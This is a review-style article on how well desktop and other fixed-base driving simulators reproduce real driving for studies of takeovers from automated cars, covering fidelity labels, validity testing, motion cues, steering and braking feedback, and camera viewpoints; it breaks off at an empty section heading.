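# Limits of low-fidelity driving simulators for studying human reactions to automated cars

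## What counts as a low-fidelity driving simulator, and what does it mean for one to be valid?

A driving simulator lets a person drive, or be driven, along a computer-generated road. Psychologists and engineers have used simulators for decades to study how people steer, brake and react to hazards. Since about 2015, much of that work has examined whether people trust automated cars, how well they supervise them and how fast they take back control when the automation reaches its limits. A few laboratories have a whole car on a moving platform, while others use a screen, a gaming wheel and a chair. Researchers use "validity" to mean how well behaviour in the simulator matches behaviour in a real car.

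In a session with a cheap simulator, the participant typically sits at a desk and watches a car drive itself down a motorway on a monitor. When an alarm sounds and a message appears on the screen, the participant grabs the wheel. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) used this kind of setup, with a Logitech G29 video-game steering wheel, pedals and a gear lever connected to the simulation program IPG CarMaker. The alarm combined a sound with a visual notice, and the driver resumed control by pushing a button on the wheel. The researchers list the lack of motion as a limitation.

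The alarm is a takeover request, a signal from an automated car asking the person to resume driving. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, shows how closely researchers control the circumstances of this request. The simulated car travels at 100 km/h, the Dutch daytime limit on motorways, while participants work on an n-back task, a memory exercise that has them compare each new item with one from a few steps earlier. The request comes at an unpredictable moment between 30 and 60 seconds into the automated drive, when the car is seven seconds, or about 194 metres, from reaching a collision on the road ahead.

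Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request until the person has resumed control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, notes that the standard definition (ISO 21959:2020) ends this period at "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop timing at the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or a button press. Others wait for the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%. Two laboratories could therefore report different takeover times for identical behaviour.

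The level of automation determines how closely the driver must watch the road before the alarm. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and has six levels, which *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) summarises as running from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully automated). At level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it throughout. At level 3, conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film but must take over on request. Most takeover research concerns this level. At level 4, high automation, the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, within the conditions its makers designed it for.

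### From the desk to the moving platform

A desktop simulator shows the road on one or a few monitors, and the participant controls the car with a gaming wheel, a gamepad or a keyboard. It has no car cab and does not move. Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the sights, sounds, forces and motion of a real car, and *Simulation for All* (2025), a guide to building transport simulators, places desktop set-ups at the lower end. The more elaborate rigs add a driver's seat and bigger screens. For example, participants in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) sat among three 55-inch displays and had a red thumb button for switching between automated and manual driving.

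The next step up is a real car body. For *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) put 34 people in a Peugeot 308 without its powertrain. A curved screen filled 180 degrees of the forward view, three monitors faced the mirrors, and the controls pushed back against the driver (force feedback). A simulator like this is still fixed-base, a term for any simulator that does not move, from a desk to a complete cab.

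A moving-base simulator stands on a platform that tilts and shifts to imitate a car's accelerations. In the largest ones, a whole car sits inside a projection dome on six powered legs, which may also move along a rail. *DISC* (2025), which introduces a dataset of simulated crashes, cites the American NADS-1 as an example of a simulator with "exceptional realism" that is hard to deploy because of high costs and logistics. Low-fidelity simulators are cheaper and portable, but they "often fall short of realism".

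### "High-fidelity" has no fixed meaning

Fidelity labels are used inconsistently. Cai and colleagues call their Peugeot simulator high-fidelity. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, use the same label for a simulator with the cockpit of a production BYD Han, a wrap-around image from three projectors and a steering wheel with programmable force feedback. Neither team describes a motion platform. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) applies "medium to high fidelity" to a setup with an adjustable seat, a steering wheel, two pedals and surround sound, running the driving game BeamNG. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) applies "medium-fidelity" to a fairly similar setup at Delft, with a seat, a wheel, pedals, a dashboard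 and three 4K screens.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, used a stricter scheme to sort 129 studies into three grades of fidelity. Desktop simulators, and any others that showed the road on computer monitors, were low fidelity. Simulators with an instrumented cab or a view wider than 120 degrees were medium, and only a motion platform or a real car counted as high. By that rule, the Peugeot and the BYD are both medium, and the three-screen rigs are low or medium depending on how wide a view they give the driver.

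People add to the confusion by using "simulator" for both the software and the physical equipment. *DISC* lists CARLA, a free driving simulation program, among the low-fidelity simulators, while Sun and colleagues run CARLA inside their "high-fidelity" one. Both usages are defensible, since the first describes a program and the second a room full of equipment. But readers can learn almost nothing from "low-fidelity" or "high-fidelity" alone, so they have to rely on a paper's description of its apparatus.

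The label "immersive" is no more reliable. *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a stationary mock-up with two seats and three LCD screens. The 31 participants rated its realism fairly high, at an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. But participants can find a simulator realistic and still behave differently in it than in a car, and only a comparison with a car can show whether they do.

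### Why so much of the research happens in simulators

Safety is the obvious reason to use a simulator. Experimenters cannot stage a crash on a public road to study what people do seven seconds before it. Even a gentler test would put some participants at risk. In *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), a team in Toronto gave takeover requests to older adults with and without cognitive impairment, in simulated day and night driving. An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve the same study on a real road after dark.

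Repeatability matters nearly as much. A simulator lets the experimenter give every participant the same obstacle at the same distance and change one thing at a time. In the Delft study with the three 4K screens, each participant went through nine takeovers that differed in traffic density and in the task the driver was doing beforehand. On a real motorway, each participant would have met different traffic.

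De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) observe in their commentary *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that most universities lack the resources to test with a real vehicle. They also suspect that the standard take-over experiment survives partly because it suits academics. A warning of five to seven seconds produces an exciting but manageable manoeuvre, few crashes that would spoil the data, and response times that suit a statistical test.

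In the best-known count of this research, Zhang and colleagues searched until December 2018 and found 129 takeover studies with 4,556 participants. Only five studies used a real car, so about 96% took place in a simulator. By 2021, de Winter and colleagues estimated that there were 200 or more takeover experiments, based on 71 new records from 2019 and 2020 alone. Liang and colleagues, whose search extends to 2025, still describe simulators as widely used and recommend high-fidelity ones for future tests of very short warnings because of the danger. The simulator share today is probably still high, but the 96% figure describes only the literature up to 2018.

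De Winter and colleagues write that university experiments typically use low-fidelity simulators and student participants. But of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, they coded only 81, or about 16%, as coming from low-fidelity simulators. Another 268 came from medium-fidelity simulators, and 171 came from motion platforms and real cars. There is much less evidence about how people behave at a desk with a gaming wheel than the size of the literature suggests.

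### Physical fidelity and behavioural validity

A simulator can resemble a car in two respects. Physical fidelity is how closely the layout of its controls, its picture and its response to steering match those of a real car. Behavioural validity is the extent to which people brake, steer, look around and feel in the simulator as they would in a car. Greater physical fidelity may often bring greater behavioural validity, but the two are only loosely related. For example, a crude simulator could rank two alarm sounds correctly, because people can hear a beep without any scenery.

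Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as the road, for example the same takeover time in seconds. It has relative validity, a weaker standard, if the differences between conditions have the same direction and a similar size as on the road, even though the values themselves differ.

Researchers usually trace this pair of terms to Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982), which compared a fixed-base simulator at the Dutch Institute for Perception TNO with an instrumented car on a straight road. Inexperienced and experienced drivers drove manually, with instructions that varied how accurately they had to steer and hold their speed. The simulator had good absolute and relative validity for speed control, but for steering within the lane it had good relative validity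 and lacked absolute validity. Blaauw attributed this to the missing bodily sensation of sideways movement, since drivers noticed rotations of the car easily enough.

The same simulator, with the same drivers on the same kind of road, was valid in a stronger sense for speed than for steering. So it makes little sense to ask whether a simulator is valid without naming the measure and the task. Even then, the answer can vary. In *De voertuigsimulator van IZF TNO*, a progress report on the TNO simulator, Blaauw, van der Horst and Godthelp found that lane control differed from real driving in both relative and absolute terms, and recommended bringing the simulator's dynamics closer to the car's.

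In the 1982 study, the simulator also separated inexperienced from experienced drivers more sharply than the real car did. If a simulator exaggerates the gap between two groups, then on a strict reading it lacks relative validity for that gap, because the size is wrong, even though the larger gap might be easier for researchers to detect.

Drivers may also react the same way in a simulator and a real car, but in a scenario that is not typical of automated driving. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of automation in test vehicles. In three quarters of them, the human driver stepped in before the system asked. In the takeover literature, by contrast, participants had received a request in 93% of the measured cases. A simulator could reproduce the timing of a test-track takeover to the tenth of a second, and we would still learn little about how drivers react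 without a warning.

### An invented example with two alarms

Suppose a team wants to choose between two takeover alarms, a beep and a vibrating seat. They test both in a real automated car on a closed track, then repeat the test on a desktop simulator with a vibrating pad on the chair. The table shows two possible results for the simulator test, and all the numbers are made up.

| Setting | Beep | Vibrating seat | Difference |
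|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 2.0 s | 2.6 s | beep faster by 0.6 s |
| Simulator, outcome A | 2.8 s | 3.4 s | beep faster by 0.6 s |
| Simulator, outcome B | 2.9 s | 2.5 s | seat faster by 0.4 s |

In outcome A, the simulator has relative validity only. Everyone is 0.8 seconds slower in the simulator than in the car, but the beep's advantage is the same size as in the car, so the team picks the right alarm. They would go wrong only if they used the simulator's times directly, for example to decide how early the car must give its warning.

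In outcome B the ranking reverses and the team picks the wrong alarm. This could happen because a real car shakes all the time, which partly hides a vibrating seat, whereas a simulator chair is still until the alarm goes off. Subtracting a constant from the simulator times would not help, because the error differs between the two alarms.

Some cases fall in between. If the beep's advantage in the simulator had been 0.1 seconds instead of 0.6, the direction would be right but the size badly wrong. Whether that counts as relative validity depends on how close the sizes must be, which a careful team decides before the experiment.

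### Why "no significant difference" is not agreement

Finding no significant difference between simulator and road does not establish that the simulator is valid, although published validation studies have reasoned as if it did. A significance test starts from the assumption of no difference and rejects it only if the data would be surprising under that assumption. Small or noisy experiments rarely produce such data, even when a real difference exists.

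In outcome A, people respond to the beep after an average of 2.0 seconds in the car and 2.8 in the simulator. Suppose twelve people are tested in each setting and individual times have a standard deviation of 1 second. That spread is realistic, since the takeover times that Liang and colleagues tabulate from three studies have standard deviations between 0.80 and 1.84 seconds. The standard error of the gap is then √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.41 seconds, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is "no significant difference" by the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet the best estimate is that people respond 0.8 seconds later in the simulator, which at 100 km/h is 22 metres of road, and the 95% confidence interval reaches up to 1.65 seconds. With 30 people in each setting the same gap would have been clearly significant, so under this rule a team can make its simulator look more valid by collecting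 less data.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that simulator and road match. The team first chooses a margin, the largest gap between the two that would not matter for its purpose. Suppose this is 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres. The test assumes that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. The team computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies between −0.3 and +0.3 seconds, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

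The twelve-person experiment rightly fails because its interval runs from 0.10 to 1.50 seconds. It would have failed even if the two averages had been identical, because the interval would still have run from −0.70 to +0.70. With 200 people in each setting and an observed gap of 0.1 seconds, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.26, and the team can claim absolute validity within its margin. With 1,000 people in each setting, the same gap would be statistically significant, but the simulator would still pass because the interval, from 0.03 to 0.17, would be within the margin.

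Researchers have to set the margin before collecting data, or they can widen it until the test passes. The margin also has to suit how the results will be used. A margin of 0.3 seconds may be acceptable for planning a seven-second warning, but it is too wide for comparing alarms that differ by 0.2 seconds.

Most laboratories cannot test 200 people, so they usually test the same people in both the car and the simulator, which requires fewer participants because each person's general quickness cancels out. However, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took back control about 1 second faster the second time than the first, so half the participants must start in the car and half in the simulator.

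Relative validity needs the same treatment, applied to the difference between the beep's advantage in one setting and its advantage in the other. This difference is zero in outcome A, where the advantage is 0.6 seconds in both settings, and one second in outcome B. Because it combines four averages instead of two, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large if every group has the same size and different people in it. With twelve people per group, the 90% interval for outcome A would extend almost a second to either side of zero, which is too wide to rule out a reversed ranking.

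## What does a driver feel in a real car that a desktop simulator leaves out?

When a real car brakes, the seat belt tightens, the driver's head tips forward and the brake pedal pushes back against the foot. On a desktop simulator the picture slows and the engine note may drop, but the chair stays still and the pedal usually works against a plain spring. People can still drive a desktop simulator because the picture shows them most of what they need to follow a road. The missing sensations matter most when a gust of wind pushes the car off course or when drivers look away from the road. Many drivers also have trouble braking smoothly in the simulator.

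### How the inner ear senses movement

Each inner ear contains two kinds of motion sensor, which together form the vestibular system. The semicircular canals, three fluid-filled loops set roughly at right angles, detect rotation. When the head starts to turn, the loops turn with it but the fluid lags behind, bending tiny hair cells that signal the brain. According to *A review of human sensory dynamics for application to models of driver* (Nash, Cole and Bigler, 2016), the canals signal roughly how fast the head is rotating during ordinary head movements. In a long, steady turn, the fluid catches up with the loops and the signal fades. In three of the four models in the review, this fading has a time constant of just under six seconds.

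The otoliths detect straight-line acceleration and tilt. They consist of small grains in a layer of jelly that rests on more hair cells. When the head accelerates forwards, the grains lag behind and drag the hairs backwards. Gravity pulls the grains backwards in the same way when the head tips back.

In physical terms, the otoliths respond to specific force, f:

f = a − g

Here a is the acceleration of the head and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which is 9.81 m/s² and points down. In a parked car a is zero, so f is 9.81 m/s² and points up, which is the upward force of the seat on each kilogram of the body. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², a fairly firm stop, f gains a backward component of 3 m/s² from the seat belt and the friction of the seat.

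Now suppose that the car is parked facing down a steep 17.8° slope. Gravity pulls the driver towards the windscreen at g × sin 17.8° = 3 m/s², and the belt and seat have to hold the body back just as they did during braking. The otoliths measure only f, so they give the same signal in both situations. Nash and colleagues trace this to Einstein's equivalence principle, which implies that any sensor of this type would have the same limitation. The brain has to distinguish the two situations using other evidence, mainly from the eyes and from the canals, which would have detected the car tipping onto the slope if it tipped fast enough.

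### Seat pressure, vibration and sound

Drivers also sense motion through their skin, which registers the pressure of the seat and belt, and through receptors in their muscles and joints, which register the effort of holding the head and limbs in place. Researchers disagree about how much these signals contribute. Nash and colleagues describe one experiment in which people with damaged vestibular systems detected motion about as well as healthy people, and another in which they did significantly worse in four directions of movement. This disagreement matters little to users of desktop simulators, which remove both vestibular and other bodily motion signals, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to replace a motion platform with a seat that presses or shakes.

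Cars also vibrate and make noise, and both change with speed and road surface. Boer, Kuge and Yamamura (2001), in *Affording Realistic Stopping Behavior*, point out that drivers in simulators without motion can use sound, and sometimes vibration in the seat or steering wheel, to tell that their speed is changing. Sound is the easiest of these cues to add to a desktop simulator, since headphones can reproduce engine, wind and tyre noise.

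### How a moving platform imitates acceleration

The otoliths respond in the same way to tilt and to acceleration, so engineers can tilt a simulator's cabin to sustain the feeling of acceleration for longer than the track allows. When the simulated car brakes, the platform first shifts the cabin backwards so that the driver feels the sudden start of the deceleration. Meanwhile, it tilts the cabin nose-down, too slowly for the driver to notice, so that gravity keeps pulling the driver forwards. It then slides the cabin back to the centre, also too slowly to notice, ready for the next manoeuvre. The picture tilts with the cabin, so the road still looks level.

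To reproduce braking at 3 m/s² by tilting, a simulator cabin must tip by 17.8°, since sin θ = a/g = 3/9.81. Engineers commonly limit the tilt rate to 3° per second so that the driver doesn't notice it, which means the full tilt takes about 6 seconds. A real car braking at 3 m/s² from 50 km/h would stop in 4.6 seconds, before the cabin had finished tilting.

The platform could fill the gap by moving along a track, but reproducing 3 seconds of the braking this way would need ½ × 3 × 3² = 13.5 metres. By then the cabin would be travelling at 9 m/s (32 km/h) and would need more track to stop. Boer and colleagues estimate that a realistic stop from 80 km/h would need more than 100 metres of rail, even with as much tilt as drivers will accept.

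No ordinary laboratory has that much room. Ford's VIRTTEX, a large moving-base simulator that holds a complete car, can move 1.6 metres in each direction, with a top speed of a little over 1.2 m/s (Greenberg, Artz and Cathey, 2003, *The Effect of Lateral Motion Cues During Simulated Driving*). Accelerating at 3 m/s², it reaches that speed in about 0.4 seconds. The cabin must then return to the centre slowly if the driver is not to feel it move. Toffin, Reymond and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Steering Wheel Torque Feedback in a Dynamic Driving Simulator*, take 0.05 m/s² as the smallest sideways acceleration that people can detect. Below this limit, the cabin would need about 9 seconds to move one metre and stop.

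Engineers therefore scale down the motion. With a scale factor of 0.5, the platform is set to reproduce only half of the car's acceleration. Boer and colleagues report that simulators generally use less than half for braking. Daimler's moving-base simulator, one of the most expensive in the world, has a rail 12.5 metres long. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance in fixed and moving base* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2015) gives its settings for motorway driving. With the car placed across the rail, the simulator reproduced 70% of sideways acceleration but only 18% of acceleration and braking. With the car placed along the rail, it reproduced 30% and 20%, so in either position the driver felt perhaps a fifth of the braking shown on the screen.

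Klüver and colleagues cite experiments in which sideways motion at 60 to 70% of full scale gave better results than full-scale motion, in one case for driving performance and in another for perceived realism. The visuals may be part of the reason, since Nash and colleagues report that people preferred motion closer to full scale when the visual scene was more realistic.

The limit of 3° per second may also be stricter than necessary. In *Roll rate thresholds and perceived realism in driving simulation* (2012), Nesti, Masone and colleagues had seven men steer through a curve at 70 km/h in a cabin on a robot arm and asked after each run whether they had felt a tilt. On average, the men noticed a sideways tilt only at 6.3° per second, though individual thresholds ranged from about 2° to nearly 10°. Nesti and colleagues recommend a limit of about 6° per second, which would halve the time the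 platform needs to tilt.

But these men were steering, and Nash and colleagues report thresholds about 1.6 times as high in people controlling a vehicle as in people only sitting in it. Someone riding in a simulated automated car might therefore notice a tilt that a driver would miss.

Drivers may do better with a tilt they can feel than with a force that comes too late. In a doctoral thesis, Jamson (2010) compared slow and fast tilting of the simulator platform. Drivers performed better with fast, noticeable tilting when the platform could not slide, but the tilt rate made little difference when it could.

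### Where steering and pedal forces come from

When a driver turns into a bend, the front tyres point slightly away from the direction the car is moving. The rubber touching the road distorts and pushes the car sideways. This push acts a few centimetres behind the axis each wheel steers around, so it also twists the wheel back towards straight ahead. Engineers call this twist self-aligning torque, and it equals the sideways force multiplied by that distance. In a brisk bend the two front tyres might together push with 4,000 newtons at a distance of 4 cm, which makes 160 newton metres at the tyres. Steering gears with a ratio of 16 to 1 would reduce this to 10 newton metres at the steering wheel, and power steering removes most of what is left.

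The driver can feel from the torque how hard the car is cornering and get some warning that the tyres are about to slide. Near the limit of grip, the rear of the contact patch starts slipping first, so the centre of the sideways force moves forward, closer to the steering axis. The steering then feels lighter even while the force is still growing. On ice it feels light from the start, and ruts and bumps also tug at the wheel. For this reason, *Steering Wheel Torque Rendering* (2014) describes the steering wheel as a source of information about the contact between car and road. Drivers are fairly sensitive to the torque. Measurements reviewed by Nash and colleagues suggest that people notice a change of about 10% in the force at the wheel.

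Fine vibration also matters. *Steering Feedback in Dynamic Driving Simulators* (Böhle, Schick and Müller, 2025) reports that engineers usually assess steering feedback only up to 30 Hz and treat anything faster as a question of comfort. In an earlier experiment, reported under the same title in 2024, 30 people compared a real car on a country road with three versions of it in a moving-base simulator. Their ratings of the steering depended on which frequencies the steering wheel and the cabin reproduced.

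A gaming wheel with force feedback contains a motor that can imitate much of this, but only as well as the software calculates the tyre forces. Common models are also weak. The Logitech G29 produces roughly 2 newton metres, while the steering motor in the Renault simulator that Toffin and colleagues used could produce 8. A spring-centred wheel pushes back only in proportion to its angle, so it feels the same when parked, at motorway speed and on ice. A keyboard returns no steering force. The driver cannot feel how far the simulated wheels have turned, because each key is either up or down and the software sets how quickly the steering angle grows.

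The brake pedal in a conventional car pushes fluid that presses the pads against the discs. It moves easily until the pads touch, then stiffens, and from there the braking depends mainly on how hard the driver presses. The driver also feels the car slow through the belt and seat and can adjust the pressure at once. Most gaming pedals have a spring and measure how far the pedal has moved, so the driver has to control a position instead of a force. Some have a rubber block or a force sensor and feel more like a real brake. With a keyboard, the brake is either on or off, unless the software smooths it.

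### What vision can supply by itself

Drivers can perceive the road ahead only by sight, and they need to see little of it to follow it. Nash and colleagues describe an experiment in which people steered as well as normal when they could see only two parts of the road, about 0.5 and 0.9 seconds ahead of the car. Any monitor can show those two parts. Drivers also judge the car's speed and direction from the way the surroundings stream past.

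The quality and width of the picture still matter. Van Leeuwen (2019), in *Eye movements in manual driving*, found that drivers in a simulator steered less well and kept their lane less accurately when the scene had no surface textures, although they looked at almost the same places. According to work cited by Klüver and colleagues, drivers need a picture 40 to 60° wide to judge speed. A single monitor 60 cm wide, seen from 70 cm away, covers about 46°, so it only just meets this requirement. Other work they cite found that lane keeping was more realistic at 120° than at 50°.

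Vision is poor at detecting changes of speed. In one experiment in the review by Nash and colleagues, forward speed had to jump by about 50% for people to notice within half a second. They would feel a much smaller jump immediately through the inner ear and the seat. People also notice a disturbance later when they can only see it. In a driving simulator experiment from the same review, they took an average of 0.56 seconds to react to a sudden gust of wind when the simulator didn't move and 0.44 seconds when it did. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 3 metres in that extra 0.12 seconds. A picture that moves while the body stays still can also make people feel sick.

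### Steering with and without motion

In one of the most useful tests of these losses, Klüver and colleagues compared five simulators with the same kind of drive on a real motorway. They tested 310 people, mostly Daimler employees, with 50 to 53 in each setting. Everyone drove manually and tried to stay 50 metres behind a car travelling at 90 km/h. While driving, they completed 20 small tasks, such as tuning the radio, calling a contact or entering an address.

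The real car was a Mercedes S-Class. The two moving-base set-ups used the Daimler simulator, with the car placed either across or along its rail. Two fixed-base simulators had a full S-Class cab, one with a 220° picture and the other with an 82° picture. The last simulator had no cab, only a seat, an S-Class dashboard and steering wheel, and three 65-inch screens that covered 83°. It was the closest to a desktop simulator, though its controls were much better than a gaming wheel.

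The researchers measured how much each driver wandered within the lane, how much the time gap to the car in front varied, and how long the tasks took. The table shows how far each simulator's results differed from those on the road, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Simulator | Wandering in lane | Variation in gap | Task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving base, car across the rail | −10% | +53% | +11% |
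| Moving base, car along the rail | +10% | +47% | +14% |
| Full cab, no motion, 220° picture | +30% | +95% | +14% |
| Full cab, no motion, 82° picture | +44% | +114% | +21% |
| Seat and dashboard, no motion, three screens | +36% | +83% | +21% |

The standard deviation of lane position was about 16 cm on the road and about 21 cm in the three-screen simulator. Motion made more difference than anything else the study varied. Widening the picture from 82° to 220° helped a little, but a complete cab seems to have added nothing. Drivers in the three-screen simulator kept their lane and gap slightly better than those in the full cab with a similar picture. That comparison is imperfect, however, because the three-screen simulator used the handling model of an older S-Class.

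According to Klüver and colleagues, motion helps because drivers sometimes look away from the road. A driver reading a menu cannot see the car drift, but can still feel it in a real car or on a moving platform. In a fixed-base simulator, the driver has no cue that the car is drifting until the next glance at the road.

Motion cannot explain the whole difference in following distance. On the motorway, other drivers could cut into a 50-metre gap, so participants may have stayed closer to the car in front and watched the gap more carefully. In the simulators, other cars never cut in. The motorway participants also had a professional driving instructor beside them.

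The researchers conclude that all five simulators had relative validity, since the differences between tasks were much the same everywhere. They also conclude that the moving-base simulator had absolute validity for lane keeping, at least with the car along the rail. The second conclusion is generous, because they did not run an equivalence test and the 95% confidence interval for that set-up runs from about 1% less wandering than on the road to 21% more, which does not rule out a sizeable error.

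Motion also affected some people more than others. In the fixed-base simulators, older participants (about 55) controlled the car worse than younger ones (about 46), and older women had the most difficulty. These differences almost disappeared on the road and in the moving-base simulator. Klüver and colleagues suggest that steering by eye alone takes conscious effort, which becomes harder to combine with a second task as people age, and that experience with computers may play a part. A researcher with only a fixed-base simulator could easily mistake these differences for real differences in driving ability.

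Greenberg and colleagues found a more serious problem at Ford. A fixed-base simulator would have exaggerated the danger of hand-held phones compared with hands-free ones. In their first experiment, 48 people drove Ford's VIRTTEX simulator with 60% of the sideways motion, and six others drove it with only the vertical vibration of the road. Gusts of wind kept pushing the car towards the edge of the lane, and it would have crossed the edge in about 4 seconds if the driver did nothing. Removing the motion greatly increased how often people left their lane while using a hand-held phone, but not when they used a hands-free phone or simply drove.

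This would be a failure of relative validity, but the evidence for it is thin. The study had only six drivers, and its statistical test treated almost a thousand trials as independent even though each driver contributed many of them. Klüver and colleagues had far more drivers and found no such distortion in lane keeping. Both results can be right, because all of the Daimler tasks made people look at a display or press buttons. If a lack of motion makes every visual task worse by a similar amount, the distortion appears only when researchers compare these tasks with ones that let drivers keep their eyes on the road. People in automated cars often look away from the road before a takeover, so the same problem could arise in simulator studies of takeovers.

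Greenberg and colleagues used a stronger design for their second experiment, in which 24 people each drove with 0, 25, 50 and 70% of the real sideways motion. They changed lanes between cones at 60 mph (97 km/h) while gusts of 25 or 55 mph hit the car. Compared with no motion, the average error in the car's heading was 0.19° smaller at 25% motion, 0.27° smaller at 50% and 0.29° smaller at 70%. The difference between 50% and 70% was not significant. Errors in the car's path between the cones stopped improving at 25%. Moving-base simulators can therefore give drivers most of the benefit with heavily reduced motion, but a desktop simulator provides no motion at all.

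In *The Effect of Simulator Motion on Driver Performance* (1982), Repa, Leucht and Wierwille divided 24 drivers among four levels of motion and varied how responsive the simulated car was. Drivers with motion steered less and stayed closer to their path. But the differences between responsive and sluggish cars appeared at every level of motion, so a simulator without motion would have led to the same comparison. The researchers add that motion seems to matter more as manoeuvres become more extreme. In *Effects of simulator motion on driver steering performance with various visual degradations*, Wolters, van der El and colleagues had twelve people steer along a winding road in gusts of wind, with and without motion, and varied how much of the road they could see. They report that motion improved steering performance in all six visual conditions, so a better view did not make it redundant.

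### Braking without deceleration

Drivers who stop a real car at a line usually brake at a nearly constant rate. In an earlier study, Boer and colleagues found that six drivers did this on the road. In a simulator, the same drivers started braking later, braked harder and eased off the brake partway through. Some had to press the accelerator again to reach the line.

The group then tested six men in Nissan's moving-base simulator, which reproduced half of the initial jolt of braking but did not tilt to sustain the feeling of deceleration. The men with simulator experience braked steadily, much as people do on the road, while the novices braked in several bursts. Boer and colleagues argue that a simulator distorts distance, speed and deceleration by different amounts, so habits from real driving no longer work. On their account, better motion could even make braking less natural if the picture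 still misrepresented speed.

In a small 2001 experiment, Siegler and colleagues had people brake with the simulator's motion platform either on or off. Without motion, they braked more abruptly at the start and reached a higher peak deceleration. De Groot, de Winter and colleagues (2009) note in *An analysis of braking measures* that several later studies of motion and braking also found differences in peak deceleration.

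Practice helps with some of this. De Groot and colleagues analysed ten stops by each of 60 people in a simulator without motion. Drivers became more consistent about where they stopped, with the standard deviation falling from 3.1 metres in the first four stops to 2.1 metres in the last four. But they still braked harshly. Their peak deceleration hardly changed, from 6.8 to 6.7 m/s², and remained well above the roughly 4.9 m/s² that Boer and colleagues give for a stop.

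Jamson and Smith (2003), in *Are You Used to It Yet*, found that drivers in a fixed-base simulator braked almost as they did in a real car on a test track after only five or six practice stops. But the adaptation did not last, so a participant who returns for another session probably needs to practise again.

### Changing or removing the steering force

Drivers seem to cope better with wrong steering forces than with missing ones. Toffin and colleagues tested five Renault employees in a moving-base simulator with a Renault Clio cockpit. The drivers did laps of a simulated test track at 60 km/h and tried to stay in the middle of the lane. The steering wheel normally resisted like a simple spring, with a torque of 1.5 newton metres per radian (57°) of steering angle. After three laps, the researchers raised this to 2.5 newton metres per radian on a straight stretch, where the drivers would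 not notice the change.

All five drivers kept their lane position within their usual lap-to-lap variation. When the researchers switched to a curved force law that levelled off at 4 newton metres, three of the five still did. Two drivers then tried the simulator with no steering torque and with torque that pushed the wrong way. They could not keep the car in the middle of the lane and chose to stop.

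These results come from only five drivers, and the most striking one from only two, so they can't establish much. *Role of steering wheel feedback on driver performance* (Toffin, Reymond and colleagues, 2007) describes a later experiment on a moving-base simulator, which again found that drivers adapted to all but extreme changes in steering force. The researchers conclude that drivers use the force mainly to hold the wheel steady at the angle they want, and do not revise their sense of how the car behaves each time the force changes.

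If that is right, a cheap spring-centred wheel may be good enough for following a lane at constant speed, and a gaming wheel with no spring and its motor switched off could be worse. A keyboard or gamepad is a different case because keys and thumbsticks return to the centre by themselves. In a scenario with ice or an emergency swerve, however, the spring would keep pushing back as before, whereas a real steering wheel would go light as the tyres lost their grip.

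## How does a camera behind or above the car change what people see and how they drive?

The camera in a driving simulation can be anywhere, and many programs let the user switch between several positions with one key. A first-person view shows the road from where the driver's eyes would be. A third-person view shows the car and the road from behind and above, and a bird's-eye view looks straight or nearly straight down. Anyone who runs a study in a racing game or a free simulation program has to choose one of these views, even if they just keep the default.

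Camera names in a simulator's menus don't reliably describe the view. In *AutoDRIVE Simulator* (2021), which describes a simulator for small autonomous vehicles, the camera labelled "Driver's Eye" follows the vehicle from behind. Readers need the camera's height, its distance behind the driver's eyes, its downward tilt and the width of its view to know what participants saw.

### Why the road seems slower from higher up

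As a car moves forward, each point on the road ahead slides down the picture. For a camera at height h, a point on a flat road at distance d appears at an angle α below the horizon, where tan α = h/d. If the car travels at speed v, the angle grows at this rate:

dα/dt = (v/h) × sin² α

The term v/h is the speed in eye heights per second. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, it is 11.6 for a driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road, but only 4.6 for a camera at 3 metres. Ten degrees below the horizon, the road therefore moves at 20° per second in the driver's view and 8° per second in the camera's. The car would have to travel at 125 km/h for the road to move as fast in the camera's view as it does in the driver's at 50 km/h.

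People have other evidence of speed besides this flow, which alone would mislead them badly when the camera is raised. At 50 km/h, the car passes about 1.2 lane markings per second if they are 12 metres apart, however high the camera is. Roadside trees, engine sound and the speedometer also help.

The measured effects are modest. Bernhard and Hecht (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Camera-Monitor Systems*, cite studies in which people underestimated their speed in a van or truck compared with a saloon car, though they add that people may simply feel safer in a large vehicle. They also cite *Image Parameters for Driving With Indirect Viewing Systems* (van Erp and Padmos, 2003), which tested drivers who could see outside only through a camera system. Higher cameras made these drivers underestimate their speed slightly.

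### Driving with a camera on the roof

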